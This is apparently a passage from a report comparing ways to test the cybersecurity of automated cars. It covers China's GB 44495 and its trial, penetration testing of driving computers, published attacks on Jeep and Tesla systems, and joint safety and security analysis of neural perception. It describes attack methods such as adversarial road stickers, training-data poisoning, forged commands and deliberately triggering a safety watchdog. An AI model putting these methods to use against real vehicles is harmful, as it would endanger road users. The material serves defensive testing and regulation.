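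Chinese authorities have publicly argued for common tests. In 2023, the Shenzhen city government issued a local vehicle-security standard and published an explanation of it, *《智能网联汽车整车信息安全技术要求》解读*. It reported that several Chinese companies had begun to assess the security of whole vehicles, but that their work was still at the research stage and had no common standard to follow. In *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明*, their notes on driving tests at closed sites, Beijing officials argue that common procedures make results reliable and comparable. Neither document shows that common tests deliver what their supporters expect. Better evidence comes from a national standard, GB 44495-2024, which its drafters tried out on real cars.

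### Documents before tests

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body issued GB 44495, *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity*, in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. UN Regulation 155 influenced the standard, according to *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Both call for a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of each vehicle, but GB 44495 also describes how to test its technical requirements. An unofficial guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), records an amendment of 28 January 2026 that removed trailers, limiting the standard to passenger and goods vehicles, and applied it to new vehicle types for which manufacturers seek approval from 1 July 2026.

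Inspectors first check the management system, which must include a process for security testing, and then the particular vehicle. The manufacturer submits a summary in Chinese of how the vehicle meets the basic requirements, with a list of more detailed documents and their version numbers. It keeps the detailed documents in secure local storage, protects them from later changes, and declares that they match the vehicle. The inspectors use the summary to plan a visit to the manufacturer's premises, where they read the detailed documents.

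The rules on language and storage probably reflect a trial audit in 2022, which the subcommittee that prepared the standard described in its notes on an early draft, *《汽车整车信息安全技术要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2022). Some joint ventures and foreign manufacturers kept part of their documentation abroad, or had it only in languages other than Chinese and English. Some foreign engineering teams did not give their Chinese partners the full risk assessment, so a joint venture could finish a car without knowing all the risks its partner had found.

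### Scans, ports and forged commands

The testers check the documents first, then test the vehicle and the relevant parts. The vehicle must work normally, with its security functions switched on. If it might move, they put it on rollers or use a road where it can run safely.

The vulnerability scan covers the systems that connect the car to the outside world, including remote-control functions and approved third-party apps. The tester runs a scanning tool and compares the results with flaws that recognised databases published at least six months earlier and rated high-risk or worse. One of these databases, NVDB-CAVD, specialises in connected vehicles. A listed flaw does not automatically fail the car, because the manufacturer may have removed it or reduced its effect, so the tester also checks the manufacturer's plan for treating known flaws.

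The six-month limit gives manufacturers time to respond and every laboratory the same cut-off, but it also lets a car pass with a serious flaw that became public five months earlier. The result also depends on the databases' ratings, since a flaw rated just below high-risk does not count. In July 2026, China's industry ministry asked for comments on a voluntary standard for classifying vehicle vulnerabilities, according to SESEC's *Three National Standards for Automotive Cybersecurity and Data Protection Proposed* (2026). Such a standard could make the ratings more consistent.

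The port comparison checks for open network ports that the car does not need. A network port is a numbered channel through which software accepts connections. The manufacturer lists the ports that the car's services need. The tester scans the car through interfaces such as Wi-Fi, its internal Ethernet and the mobile network, then compares the open ports with the list. Another laboratory could easily repeat this test, but it would rely on the same list, so it would also miss any unnecessary port that the manufacturer had listed.

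Two further tests concern remote commands, such as unlocking the doors from a phone. In the first, the tester logs in to the remote-control app and checks that a genuine command works. This helps rule out a lost connection as the reason if a forged command later fails. In the second, the tester sends forged commands and altered versions of genuine ones, and checks whether the car executes them.

For the second test, the manufacturer supplies a file that describes when each command applies and who may use it, and the tester sends commands that go beyond those permissions. For example, the tester might try to unlock the doors as a user who may only check the battery level. The car must also keep a log of remote commands for at least six months, with the time, sender, target and result of each.

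These procedures are closer to functional security tests than to penetration tests, because the tester does not then look for another way to take control of the car.

### The trial in 2022

Twenty-four manufacturers offered to take part in a trial of the draft standard, which contained 80 test items. The subcommittee chose 12, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Geely and NIO, and assigned them at random to six test laboratories. It chose manufacturers partly for how well developed their security work already was, so the trial probably shows the procedures under favourable conditions.

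| Group of requirements | Test items | Method accepted | Method needed changes | Not tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External connections | 15 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Communications | 40 | 25 | 8 | 7 |
| Software updates | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Data and code | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 54 | 17 | 9 |

The laboratories tried 71 items, and the subcommittee accepted the methods for 54 of them, or 76%. Nine items were not tried. Seven of these involved direct communication between vehicles and their surroundings, which none of the cars supported, and an existing standard already covered the other two.

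Some of the difficulties came from testing cars that were connected to working services. One procedure required testers to replace genuine security certificates with forged ones, to see whether the car and the manufacturer's server would still accept each other. The servers also supported customers' cars, so the test risked disrupting those cars. Another procedure required testers to inspect the car's messages to confirm that it encrypted confidential data as the manufacturer claimed. Some cars sent all their traffic through an encrypted connection, and this protection made the test impossible because testers could not see the messages inside. The subcommittee decided to accept documentary evidence instead.

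The trial showed that laboratories could carry out most of the procedures, but not that they would get the same results, because the subcommittee reported no comparison in which two laboratories tested the same car. Such a comparison would be a fairly inexpensive way to check repeatability, which is one of the main arguments for prescribed tests.

### How the standard sets the scope

Even with a prescribed list, not every car goes through every test. Before testing starts, the assessors use the manufacturer's risk assessment to decide which requirements apply and which parts of the vehicle to test, so the manufacturer still influences the scope. If it considers a listed measure irrelevant to its risks, it must explain why. If the listed measures are not enough, it must add others and justify them.

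It also supplies much of the information the testers need. During the trial, manufacturers explained some details in meetings and showed others only at their own premises. For the most sensitive items, such as access to the software that starts the update system, their engineers brought the tools to the laboratory and took them away afterwards.

According to the notes on the draft, if a requirement is irrelevant to the vehicle, the assessors review the manufacturer's explanation and run no test. If it is relevant, they test the vehicle or, where that is impractical, read a third-party test report from the development stage. They review any measures the manufacturer has added but do not test them.

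Suppose the maker of the motorway pilot adds a check that compares obstacles detected by lidar with radar measurements. The check is not on the prescribed list, so under the draft's rules the assessors would read the manufacturer's evidence, but no laboratory would test the check by sending the lidar a false signal. The manufacturer would still have to test it, because the standard requires manufacturers to verify that their security measures work.

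### When a changed model needs new tests

A changed model counts as the same type if the changes do not affect certain features. The management system must still be effective, and the electrical and electronic architecture and security measures must be the same. The central gateway, the update system and the parts that connect to the mobile network must also have the same hardware and software versions, apart from differences that do not affect security. The car must have no additional wireless or physical interfaces, and it must connect directly to the same manufacturer's server address.

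If one of these features changes, the manufacturer may still avoid full testing. For example, a car with a new gateway computer needs to be tested only on the requirements related to the gateway, as long as the architecture, security measures and types of interface stay the same. A car with an additional type of wireless interface does not qualify for this reduced testing.

The list of features does not mention cameras, lidars or perception models. A new lidar might count as a change to the architecture, but a new version of the sign-reading network probably would not. A manufacturer could then replace the network without repeating any of these security tests, although China's separate standard on software updates, GB 44496, would still apply.

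### No tests of sensor inputs or learned models

The technical requirements in GB 44495 cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, the same four groups as in the trial. None of them tests sensor inputs or the behaviour of a learned model. The drafters decided in 2020 to write general requirements for all road vehicles, regardless of their level of driving automation, so a robotaxi must meet the same requirements as a car that a person always drives. In the draft, they also exempted communication between wireless sensors and the car's other equipment from the rule on protecting messages against alteration.

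Some requirements do protect a perception model's files. The draft required the car to prevent unauthorised changes to critical data and let the manufacturer decide which data were critical, which could include the model's weights. The update system also had to check that each package was genuine and unaltered. These measures can stop an attacker from replacing a model in the car, but they do not show whether the original model misreads an altered sign.

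The motorway pilot could therefore pass all of these tests and still be vulnerable to the three attacks in the earlier example. None of the tests shows the camera an altered speed-limit sign or presents the lidar with a false obstacle. The car's check on update packages would also accept the tampered model, because it carries a genuine signature. Inspectors might notice a weak release process when they review the management system, but the vehicle tests would not reveal it.

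China's component standards are more detailed, though voluntary. The *Technical Requirements and Test Methods for Cybersecurity of On-board Information Interactive System* (2021) covers the hardware, communication protocols, operating systems, applications and data of the units that exchange information with the outside world. The *Technical requirements and test methods for cybersecurity of vehicle gateway* (2021) and the *Technical requirements and test methods for cybersecurity of vehicle diagnostic interfaces* (2024) are similar. Each standard deals with a component that many cars have in similar form, and none deals with cameras, lidar or perception models.

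### What the automated driving standard adds

A second mandatory Chinese standard, GB 44721-2026, covers the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, excluding automated parking. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. The manufacturer must manage safety throughout the system's life and keep a safety file, which assessors review before confirming its claims with tests. Testers use existing national standards for trials on tracks, on public roads and in simulation.

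The standard contains extra requirements for all Level 4 systems and for Level 3 systems on expressways, which would include the motorway pilot. *China* (2026), by IGARR, a Brussels institute that follows vehicle regulation, reported these requirements before the final text appeared. Even under this standard, common tests are only part of the assessment, because the safety file contains the manufacturer's own case for its system.

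Track and road tests exercise the perception pipeline, since a car that misses a pedestrian or misreads an ordinary sign may drive badly enough to fail. But an attacker looks for inputs that make a good system go wrong, and those inputs may never occur in ordinary traffic. The ministry's account of GB 44721, as the guide summarises it, includes no deliberate attack on sensors or models. The standard therefore adds whole-vehicle driving tests but apparently leaves the gap in GB 44495 open.

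China may fill some of this gap with guidance. On 10 November 2026, a national subcommittee published drafts of six guides on AI in vehicles, with comments due by 10 December. They include guides on information security, on risk assessment, and on testing driving systems that use a single end-to-end network. The six guides would not be mandatory, so a manufacturer could sell a car in China without following them. A draft standard for Beijing, *信息安全 无人平台智能感知安全分析技术规范* (2025), concerns the security of perception in unmanned platforms.

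### Guidance on test methods

Other standards bodies have described test methods without requiring every vehicle to pass them. SAE International issued *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (J3322) as an information report on 3 May 2025. A task force on security testing wrote it for the SAE council that deals with passenger cars and light trucks. Manufacturers and suppliers can use such a report to agree on what a method involves, but it neither obliges them to use the method nor sets a result that the vehicle must achieve.

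ISO and SAE are preparing TR 8477, a companion to ISO/SAE 21434. Wooderson (2025) pointed out in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* that the existing standard's requirements on verification and validation are very general. Verification means checking that the design meets its security requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements protect the vehicle adequately in use. TR 8477 will give further guidance on both and refer to J3322 for test methods. As a technical report, it will contain information but no requirements, and it will describe the objectives of security tests without prescribing particular solutions.

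In December 2025, Wooderson expected the document to be published in the first quarter of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as a draft in *Road vehicles*. Once published, it could make tests at different companies more alike, but an authority could not fail a car for departing from it unless another rule made it binding.

### Whether one procedure can fit every vehicle

*A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity Validation* (Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single procedure for the whole vehicle and its whole life is infeasible. Vehicles are complex, and their very different systems may each fall under several standards. Large manufacturers also have their own established test procedures, some of which grew out of their coding rules or work on functional safety.

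The researchers reviewed government documents, standards and academic papers, and held workshops with industry representatives from the European Union, China, Japan and North America. They also sent a questionnaire to experts at manufacturers, suppliers and engineering companies, asking what they tested, how they chose their tests and which tools they used. The published results give fractions but not the number of respondents, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are.

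About two-thirds of the respondents used functional tests and penetration tests. Only a third had a baseline set of tests that they applied to every system. Most decided case by case what to test, and a third had not yet adopted the verification and validation processes of ISO/SAE 21434. Respondents mainly tested electronic control units and were only beginning to look at driving automation. Much of the work was manual and relied on general-purpose IT security tools.

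These answers describe what companies did in about 2022 or 2023, shortly after Regulation 155 began to apply. They show that common tests were rare, but not that such tests cannot work. Roberts and colleagues attribute the lack of detailed whole-vehicle tests to the immaturity of the field. They found that some Asian standards already described tests of single components in detail, and they list a Japanese industry group's guide to penetration tests of control units among several such documents. They also found that rules elsewhere left authorities and manufacturers a lot of room for interpretation, which a supporter of prescribed tests could use as an argument for more precise rules.

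Supporters can also reply that a fixed test need not cover the whole vehicle or its whole life. Most connected cars have open ports and accept remote commands, and a common test of these features would be useful even if each manufacturer designed the rest of its tests. One company in the survey used a baseline of this kind, checking every wired and wireless interface as a possible way into the vehicle. GB 44495, which China completed after the survey, takes the same approach on a larger scale, and its trial suggests that laboratories can apply most of a fixed list of tests to cars from different manufacturers.

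The reply is less convincing for perception. A forged unlock command has much the same purpose in any car, but a pattern that misleads one camera network may have no effect on another. If an authority published one altered sign as the official test, manufacturers could add pictures of it to their training data and pass, while their models remained vulnerable to other alterations. Regulators could avoid this by standardising the laboratory's time, equipment and access to the model, and letting the testers design a new alteration for each car. The result would then depend partly on the testers' skill, so two laboratories might reach different verdicts on the same model.

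## The view that testers should attack the running system first

Risk analysis and prescribed tests rely on the manufacturer's documents, such as architecture diagrams and lists of open ports. Some penetration testers distrust these documents because they describe the planned system, which may differ from the one an attacker faces. These testers would start with the running software and its code, and use what they find to shape the threat model.

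Zhendong Ma, a cybersecurity engineer at the self-driving lorry company PlusAI, argued in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) that testers should attack the running system first. Ma believes the usual automotive methods suit older designs, in which each computer did a limited job and had clear connections to the outside. A driving computer, by contrast, runs millions of lines of code, and its programs constantly exchange data. Ma considers these internal exchanges the most dangerous place for an attack, because each program treats whatever sends it data as legitimate.

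### An open socket inside the driving computer

Ma imagines a driving computer whose programs communicate through the Data Distribution Service, a messaging standard that recent versions of the Robot Operating System also use. The messaging software opens a socket that any process on the computer can connect to, without checking the process's identity. An attacker who took over a minor program, such as one that uploads diagnostic logs, could send false messages to perception, planning and control. The planner might receive a report of an obstacle that no sensor had detected.

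In this example, the TARA did not include the socket because the analysts had worked from architecture diagrams, and the socket was two levels of detail below them. A diagram may show an arrow from perception to planning, but not whether the planning software checks where a message came from.

Even a correct entry in a TARA can leave out what engineers need to know. Ma gives the example of an entry for an attacker who sends malformed sensor data to the localisation software. Someone who reads the code might find three separate weaknesses behind it:

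- The software does not check the length of incoming data before it unpacks them, so a malformed message could crash it or let the attacker run code.
- The programs exchange data through shared memory, an area that several of them can use, and the permissions let too many programs write there.
- The software accepts messages from any sender.

Each weakness needs a different repair, so an implementation-level threat model would record which processes can reach each channel, what permissions they have, and which version of each software library handles the data. Ma recommends mapping these channels first, with priority for those that affect the vehicle's movement, then probing the system before finishing the threat model. The team would then feed its findings into the ISO/SAE 21434 process, which Ma regards as a necessary minimum.

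This requires access to the code. According to Ma, most companies give their security team design documents and interviews with developers, so the team learns only what the developers think to mention. Ma also expects hands-on work to overturn half of a team's initial assumptions, but gives no data for this estimate.

### Using a safety watchdog to stop the car

A safety watchdog monitors the driving system for signs of failure and brings the vehicle to a controlled stop when it detects one. Ma points out that an attacker who knows what triggers the watchdog can stop the vehicle at will. In the motorway pilot, the attacker might only need to delay the lidar messages until the watchdog treats the sensor as broken. The attacker would not have to forge a convincing obstacle, and every component would work as designed.

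Ma makes a similar point about positioning. Localisation software tolerates noisy measurements, so it may accept a spoofed satellite signal as plausible. The estimated position then drifts, and the planner cannot check it.

Analysts could find both of these problems without touching the code, just by asking what happens if the car stops for no reason or gets its position wrong. Benyahya and colleagues, for example, rated an attack with false satellite-positioning data in their TARA. The socket, the unsafe unpacking and the shared memory are better arguments for hands-on testing, because diagrams rarely show such details.

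### What testers have reached in real systems

Ma's examples are hypothetical, but researchers have attacked real cars, driving computers and driving software for more than a decade.

| Case | Access needed | What the researchers reached | Effect on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | The mobile network that served the car | Steering, brakes, engine and transmission | None |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2019: steering | Remote entry over the mobile network or Wi-Fi | The driving computer, and through it the steering | None; the attack bypassed perception |
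| Tesla Autopilot, 2019: lanes and wipers | The car's surroundings | The car's path and its wipers | Wrong outputs from the vision system |
| Tesla Autopilot hardware, from 2023 | Possession of the circuit board | Software, stored data and secret keys | None directly, but others could study the model |
| Pwn2Own Automotive, 2026: Tesla entry | A USB port in the car | The infotainment computer | None |
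| Apollo and Autoware | Control of a simulated traffic scene | Errors in planning and control | None in the flaws described here |
| CAN XL, 2026 | Control of one computer inside the vehicle | Messages between computers on a test bench | Not shown, but possible if sensor data use the network |

The Jeep attack closely resembles Ma's example. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, attacked a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its infotainment system. A simple port scan revealed a service that the car's programs used to exchange messages. According to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*, the service ran with full privileges and did not require authentication, though it could have. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, confirmed that an attacker could reach the service from the Sprint mobile network. The researchers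 needed further work to reach the network that carries driving commands. They could then interfere with the steering and brakes and shut off the engine, according to Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day*.

ISO/SAE 21434 did not exist in 2015, so the case does not show that a modern TARA would miss such a flaw. The port comparison in GB 44495 might now catch it.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) came closer to perception. The lab had shown in 2018 how to break into the Autopilot computer of a Tesla Model S remotely, and it then studied the internal workings of a later software version. Camera images passed between programs through shared memory, so a program that could write there might in principle change what the vision network received. Another program turned the vision system's output into steering commands. These commands carried counters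 and timestamps that defeated simple forgeries, so the team altered that program while it was running to make it put false steering angles into otherwise valid commands.

A team member could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad. This worked without limits when the car was parked or using adaptive cruise control at high speed, but only up to about 8 km/h when the driver had just shifted from reverse to drive. A robustness test of the vision network would not have revealed the problem, because the gamepad could steer the car even if the network detected the road correctly.

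Tencent Keen Security Lab's other two attacks did not require access to the computer. An image on a television in front of the windscreen turned on the wipers, and stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane. Taking the software apart had helped the researchers find these weaknesses, which an outsider could then exploit. In a reply that the lab published, Tesla dismissed the wiper test as unrealistic and pointed out that drivers can override Autopilot. Tesla had also fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack before the lab reported it.

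Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked the Autopilot hardware by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply, which made the chip accept software it should have rejected. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the summary of a talk from December 2023, says they gained full control of the computer and obtained its code, user data, and a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They had bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*.

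Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, used much the same attack on the next generation of the hardware and found no new protection against it. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The rate is low, but someone who owns the board can keep trying. They could extract the key that protects the model's weights, though two of the chip's deeper keys appeared to be safe. The attack does not change what any car perceives, but it could give other researchers or attackers the white-box access they need to design physical adversarial examples.

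A finding like this can change a TARA. In the earlier example of the altered speed-limit sign, a manufacturer that counted its weights as critical information gave the attack 21 points, which meant low feasibility and a risk value of 2. Suppose that a team follows a published method and extracts the weights from a second-hand computer within a month. The team needs no inside knowledge (0 points instead of 11), but it does need specialised equipment (4 instead of 0) and experts in both hardware and machine learning (8 instead of 6). The total falls to 16, which raises feasibility to medium and the risk value to 3. Developing the method in the first place would probably have added many more points for time, so publication alone can make an attack more feasible.

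Old hardware can also become easier to attack while cars still depend on it. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (2025) describes how a researcher defeated the start-up protection of a chip used in Autopilot versions 2 and 2.5, which Tesla began fitting in 2016 and 2017.

### What a hacking contest reveals

Pwn2Own Automotive is a yearly contest in Tokyo in which teams attack car equipment for prizes. Teams demonstrated 49 previously unknown flaws in 2025 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025) and 76 in 2026 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). Most of the targets were chargers and infotainment units.

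In 2026 the organisers offered between $200,000 and $500,000 for running code on Tesla's Autopilot computer, according to the contest rules from Zero Day Initiative. Nobody on the schedule Childs published tried for this prize. The only Tesla entry came from the security company Synacktiv, which combined two flaws to take over the infotainment computer through a USB port.

The lack of Autopilot entries does not show that Autopilot is secure. The rules excluded most attacks that require physical access, and only attacks that ran code on the target could earn a reward. Neither the Berlin team's method nor an altered road sign would have qualified.

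A flaw in the infotainment system, or in the unit that handles the car's mobile connection, can still be the first step towards the perception pipeline. NCC Group's *Tesla Telematics Control Unit ADB Auth Bypass* describes how someone with physical access to that unit, running 2025 software, could take full control of it through a port on its casing. The attacker would need a further step to reach the driving computer.

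### Flaws in open-source driving software

Researchers can study the code of Autoware and of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, without breaking into a car. *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles* (Jing, 2025) lists several earlier studies that used simulated traffic to find flaws in both systems. One team found nine flaws that can stop the vehicle from moving. An attacker who could arrange the right traffic scene would get much the same result as one who triggered Ma's watchdog.

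Jing tested the part of Apollo that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. In simulation, the car strayed from its planned path and could not complete some basic manoeuvres, such as a full turn. Jing traced these failures to 14 new bugs, which the developers acknowledged. The bugs show that the implementation can differ from the design even when perception and planning work correctly. But they are safety defects, and a penetration tester would still have to show that an attacker could exploit them.

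### Flaws in a standard for in-vehicle networks

In September 2026, Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* reported seven flaws in CAN XL, the newest version of the network that connects computers inside many cars. An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could replace messages, take other computers offline, or send different information to different systems. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that imitates a vehicle network. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, and one company has released a fix for its device.

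The effect on perception would depend on the car's design. In the Tesla that Keen Lab studied, radar data travelled over an older version of CAN, while the main cameras connected directly to the driving computer. An attacker on a similar CAN XL network might therefore be able to alter the radar data but not the camera images.

*11 reason to use CAN XL*, a January 2026 presentation by a supplier of CAN equipment, had listed easy detection of illegal messages among the network's advantages (Lennartsson, 2026). The Georgia Tech team found that several of its attacks were harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN. This supports Ma's advice to test assumptions on real equipment. But the flaws are in the standard's rules, and the team's paper is a formal analysis, meaning a mathematical study of those rules. A sufficiently precise analysis on paper can therefore find serious flaws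 too, and these flaws affect every device that follows the standard.

### Tools that find flaws and attack paths

Jing used an AI model to help find the causes of the 14 bugs in Apollo. A fuzzing program first generated traffic scenes and scored how well the car followed its planned path. In 100 rounds it found 46 violations, compared with 3 for an earlier tool. Jing then gave graphs of the car's behaviour and a diagram of the controller to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. The model compared the graphs and diagram with the source code and suggested where the fault might be, and Jing checked its suggestions by running the software.

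The check matters because a model can propose a plausible but wrong cause. Jing submitted the thesis in June 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. A similar tool might now need less preparation, though it would still need the source code.

Jing and colleagues also built CarVal, a program that finds attack paths passing through several of a car's computers. It applies logical rules to a description of the car's internal network and a database of threats, then rates the risk of each path. The researchers mapped the networks of five real cars and carried out attacks along the paths CarVal found. In three of the cars, they got from the infotainment system's web browser, past the gateway, to the computer that controls body functions such as the doors. Testers and analysts can thus take turns, with testers mapping the real car and analysts using that map to model which paths to attack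 next.

### The stages of a penetration test

Suppose a manufacturer commissions a penetration test of the motorway pilot's driving computer. The test begins with scoping, in which the manufacturer and the testers agree in writing on the hardware and software versions, the attacker's starting position, what is off limits and when to stop. They also define success, which for a perception test might mean making the car brake for a false obstacle. The Pwn2Own rules are a useful model because they specify the exact equipment, exclude certain methods, require the contestant to run code on the target, and allow three attempts of ten minutes each. The testers would try the attack on a bench or a closed track and leave alone any servers that support customers' cars.

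The testers then gather information. They can find flaws faster if they have source code, design documents and a list of software libraries, but they learn more about what an outsider could achieve if they work without these. One security expert told Jing that other departments often refuse to share details, which makes tests less efficient.

Next, the testers map the interfaces by listing every connection to the computer, including camera links, network ports and debugging ports, and every channel between its programs. For each one, they record who can send data, whether the receiver checks the sender, and what privileges the receiving program has. They compare this map with the architecture diagram and immediately add any undocumented channel, such as Ma's socket, to the threat model.

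Testers use the map to choose targets, starting with channels that lead to braking or steering. They look for flaws by reviewing the code that unpacks messages, sending it malformed data, and checking the permissions on shared memory. If the software crashes, they still have to find out whether an attacker could cause the crash from the agreed starting position and what would happen to the car.

To answer this, they combine flaws into a complete attack and follow its effect through the pipeline. If they inject a false obstacle, they check whether it appears in the object list, whether the tracker keeps it, whether the planner changes the trajectory, and whether the brakes respond. They also run the same scene without the attack, because the car might have braked anyway. They repeat each attack and count both failures and successes, as the Berlin team did.

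The report gives the versions, preconditions, steps, logs and attack success rate so that another team can reproduce the result. It should also list what the testers did not have time to examine, since readers may otherwise assume those parts are secure. The analysts use the measured time, skill and equipment the attack required to correct the feasibility ratings in the TARA.

After the engineers repair the flaws, the testers repeat the original attack on the new version. They also try variations, because a repair may block one malformed message and let a similar one through. For Ma's socket, they would check that the planner now rejects unknown senders and still receives genuine messages in time.

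### Cost, repeatability and the tester's skill

Critics of this approach can point to the time and effort it takes. The Jeep researchers had spent a year on connected vehicles, according to Fortune (2015). Tesla acknowledged that Keen Lab's work had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. A manufacturer's own testers would work faster with the source code, but would have to repeat part of the work whenever the software changed. Analysis on paper also takes time. One expert told Jing that listing the assets often takes more than half the time spent on a TARA, because the documents are incomplete.

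Results can also be hard to reproduce and depend on who does the test. In the first-day results of Pwn2Own 2026, Childs recorded five failures by teams that had prepared their attacks in advance. Six teams attacked the same Alpine infotainment unit that day. Five succeeded, and only one of them relied on a flaw that somebody else had already found. A manufacturer that had hired just one of the six teams would have missed most of the flaws, and might have found none if it had hired the team that failed.

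A TARA's results also depend on who does it. Jing and colleagues interviewed 15 security experts between November 2022 and March 2023, and everyone who worked on TARAs complained that they lack objective criteria. One said a manufacturer and its supplier could reach very different results for the same product. Hands-on tests at least produce something others can check. Another expert's team had to build a working attack before developers would agree to update old software components.

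Supporters of risk analysis can also reply that ISO/SAE 21434 already lets test findings update the TARA, so Ma's approach requires no new standard. In practice, companies may not do this often. Three of the experts described their TARAs as mostly reactive, and one said the team did a TARA when developers wanted to remove a security function or add a feature, though the standard expects more regular work.

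A manufacturer also can't follow Ma's order of work for every decision, because it chooses its sensors and networks before it has a running system to attack. The Georgia Tech researchers want the CAN XL rules changed now, before manufacturers build them into the hardware of millions of cars. For decisions like these, the first threat model has to be based on designs and standards, and testers can correct it once there is a prototype.

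## The view that safety and security should be assessed together

A neural network that processes camera images can miss a stationary lorry because the sun is low, the windscreen is scratched, or someone has put a misleading pattern on the lorry. In each case, the planner receives an object list without the lorry. Under the usual standards, a manufacturer's safety engineers handle the first two causes and its security engineers handle the third. The two teams use different methods and may never compare their results.

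Some researchers believe that assessing safety and security separately hides shared weaknesses. If the safety team finds that a network is unreliable in glare, the security team needs to know, because an attacker could wait for a sunny evening. A pattern that penetration testers use to fool the sign reader may reveal a weakness that a badly worn sign would trigger without any attacker.

### How a HARA differs from a TARA

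Safety engineers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the method in ISO 26262, to identify how a function could malfunction, combine each malfunction with a driving situation, and rate the resulting hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is whether the driver or other people could still prevent the harm, and its worst grade, C3, means they probably could not. The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The engineers then set a safety goal for each serious hazard.

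A TARA uses the same severity ratings as a HARA, so the two methods give largely the same rating for how bad a crash would be. A HARA bases the likelihood of the crash on how often the dangerous situation arises, while a TARA bases it on how hard the attack would be.

### One workflow for both analyses

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes carrying out the HARA and the TARA step by step on the same item. The analysts define the item once, then list its functions and possible malfunctions for the HARA and its assets for the TARA. Next, they identify and rate the hazards and threat scenarios. The HARA ends in safety goals, and the TARA ends in security goals and decisions on how to treat each risk.

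Their example is the camera perception of a car at Level 3 or above. They list six assets: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the neural network, the perception outputs, the computer's runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model. They analyse only the first three, because they consider the others not directly affected by the limitations of neural networks. They take five such limitations from earlier work:

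- Lack of generalisation: the network performs poorly on things unlike its training data.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs so much computing power that its output may come late.
- Lack of explainability: engineers cannot easily find out why the network gave a particular output.
- Lack of plausibility: the network confidently reports things that cannot be true, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
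- Lack of robustness: small changes to the input, including deliberate ones, cause errors.

For each limitation, the researchers describe a hazard and at least one threat. Three of the pairs show how the priorities can differ.

| Limitation | Safety analysis | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A late output prevents timely braking or steering, and the driver cannot take over in time (C3). | Rapid scene changes slow the network: medium feasibility, medium risk. Outputs reach the planner late: low feasibility, low risk. |
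| Plausibility | A false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre, but the driver may regain control (C2). | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene: low feasibility, medium risk. |
| Robustness | A crafted input causes a misclassification, and a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on (C3). | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road: medium feasibility, high risk. Altered images poison the training data: high feasibility, high risk. |

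In the security analysis, late outputs are an acceptable risk with monitoring, because the delay is considered an internal problem that an attacker could not easily cause. A security team working alone might therefore do little about delays that the safety team considers dangerous. The researchers consider implausible outputs a greater problem for security than for safety, because an attacker could mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses. Robustness is a priority for both teams.

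Part of this difference comes from the researchers' assumptions about the driver. The plausibility row includes a driver who may regain control, while the robustness row has none. If both rows described the same Level 4 car, nobody could correct the false obstacle either, and its safety rating would probably be worse. The robustness hazard is also itself an attack, so the HARA does not independently assess how the same weakness would cause accidents.

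The high feasibility assigned to poisoning is doubtful too. The researchers justify it by saying that images are easy to inject, which may be true of a public dataset that accepts uploads. An attacker would find it harder to reach a manufacturer's private recordings. Analysts would examine those barriers in the training pipeline, but the workflow leaves it out.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or review by other experts. Their example shows how to put the safety and security analyses side by side, but a manufacturer should not copy its ratings.

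### What the safety standards ask about robustness

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a neural network can miss a lorry while every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem, which it calls the safety of the intended functionality, including performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) connects the standard directly with rare situations that differ from a model's training data. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard covers robustness but does not explicitly mention deep neural networks.

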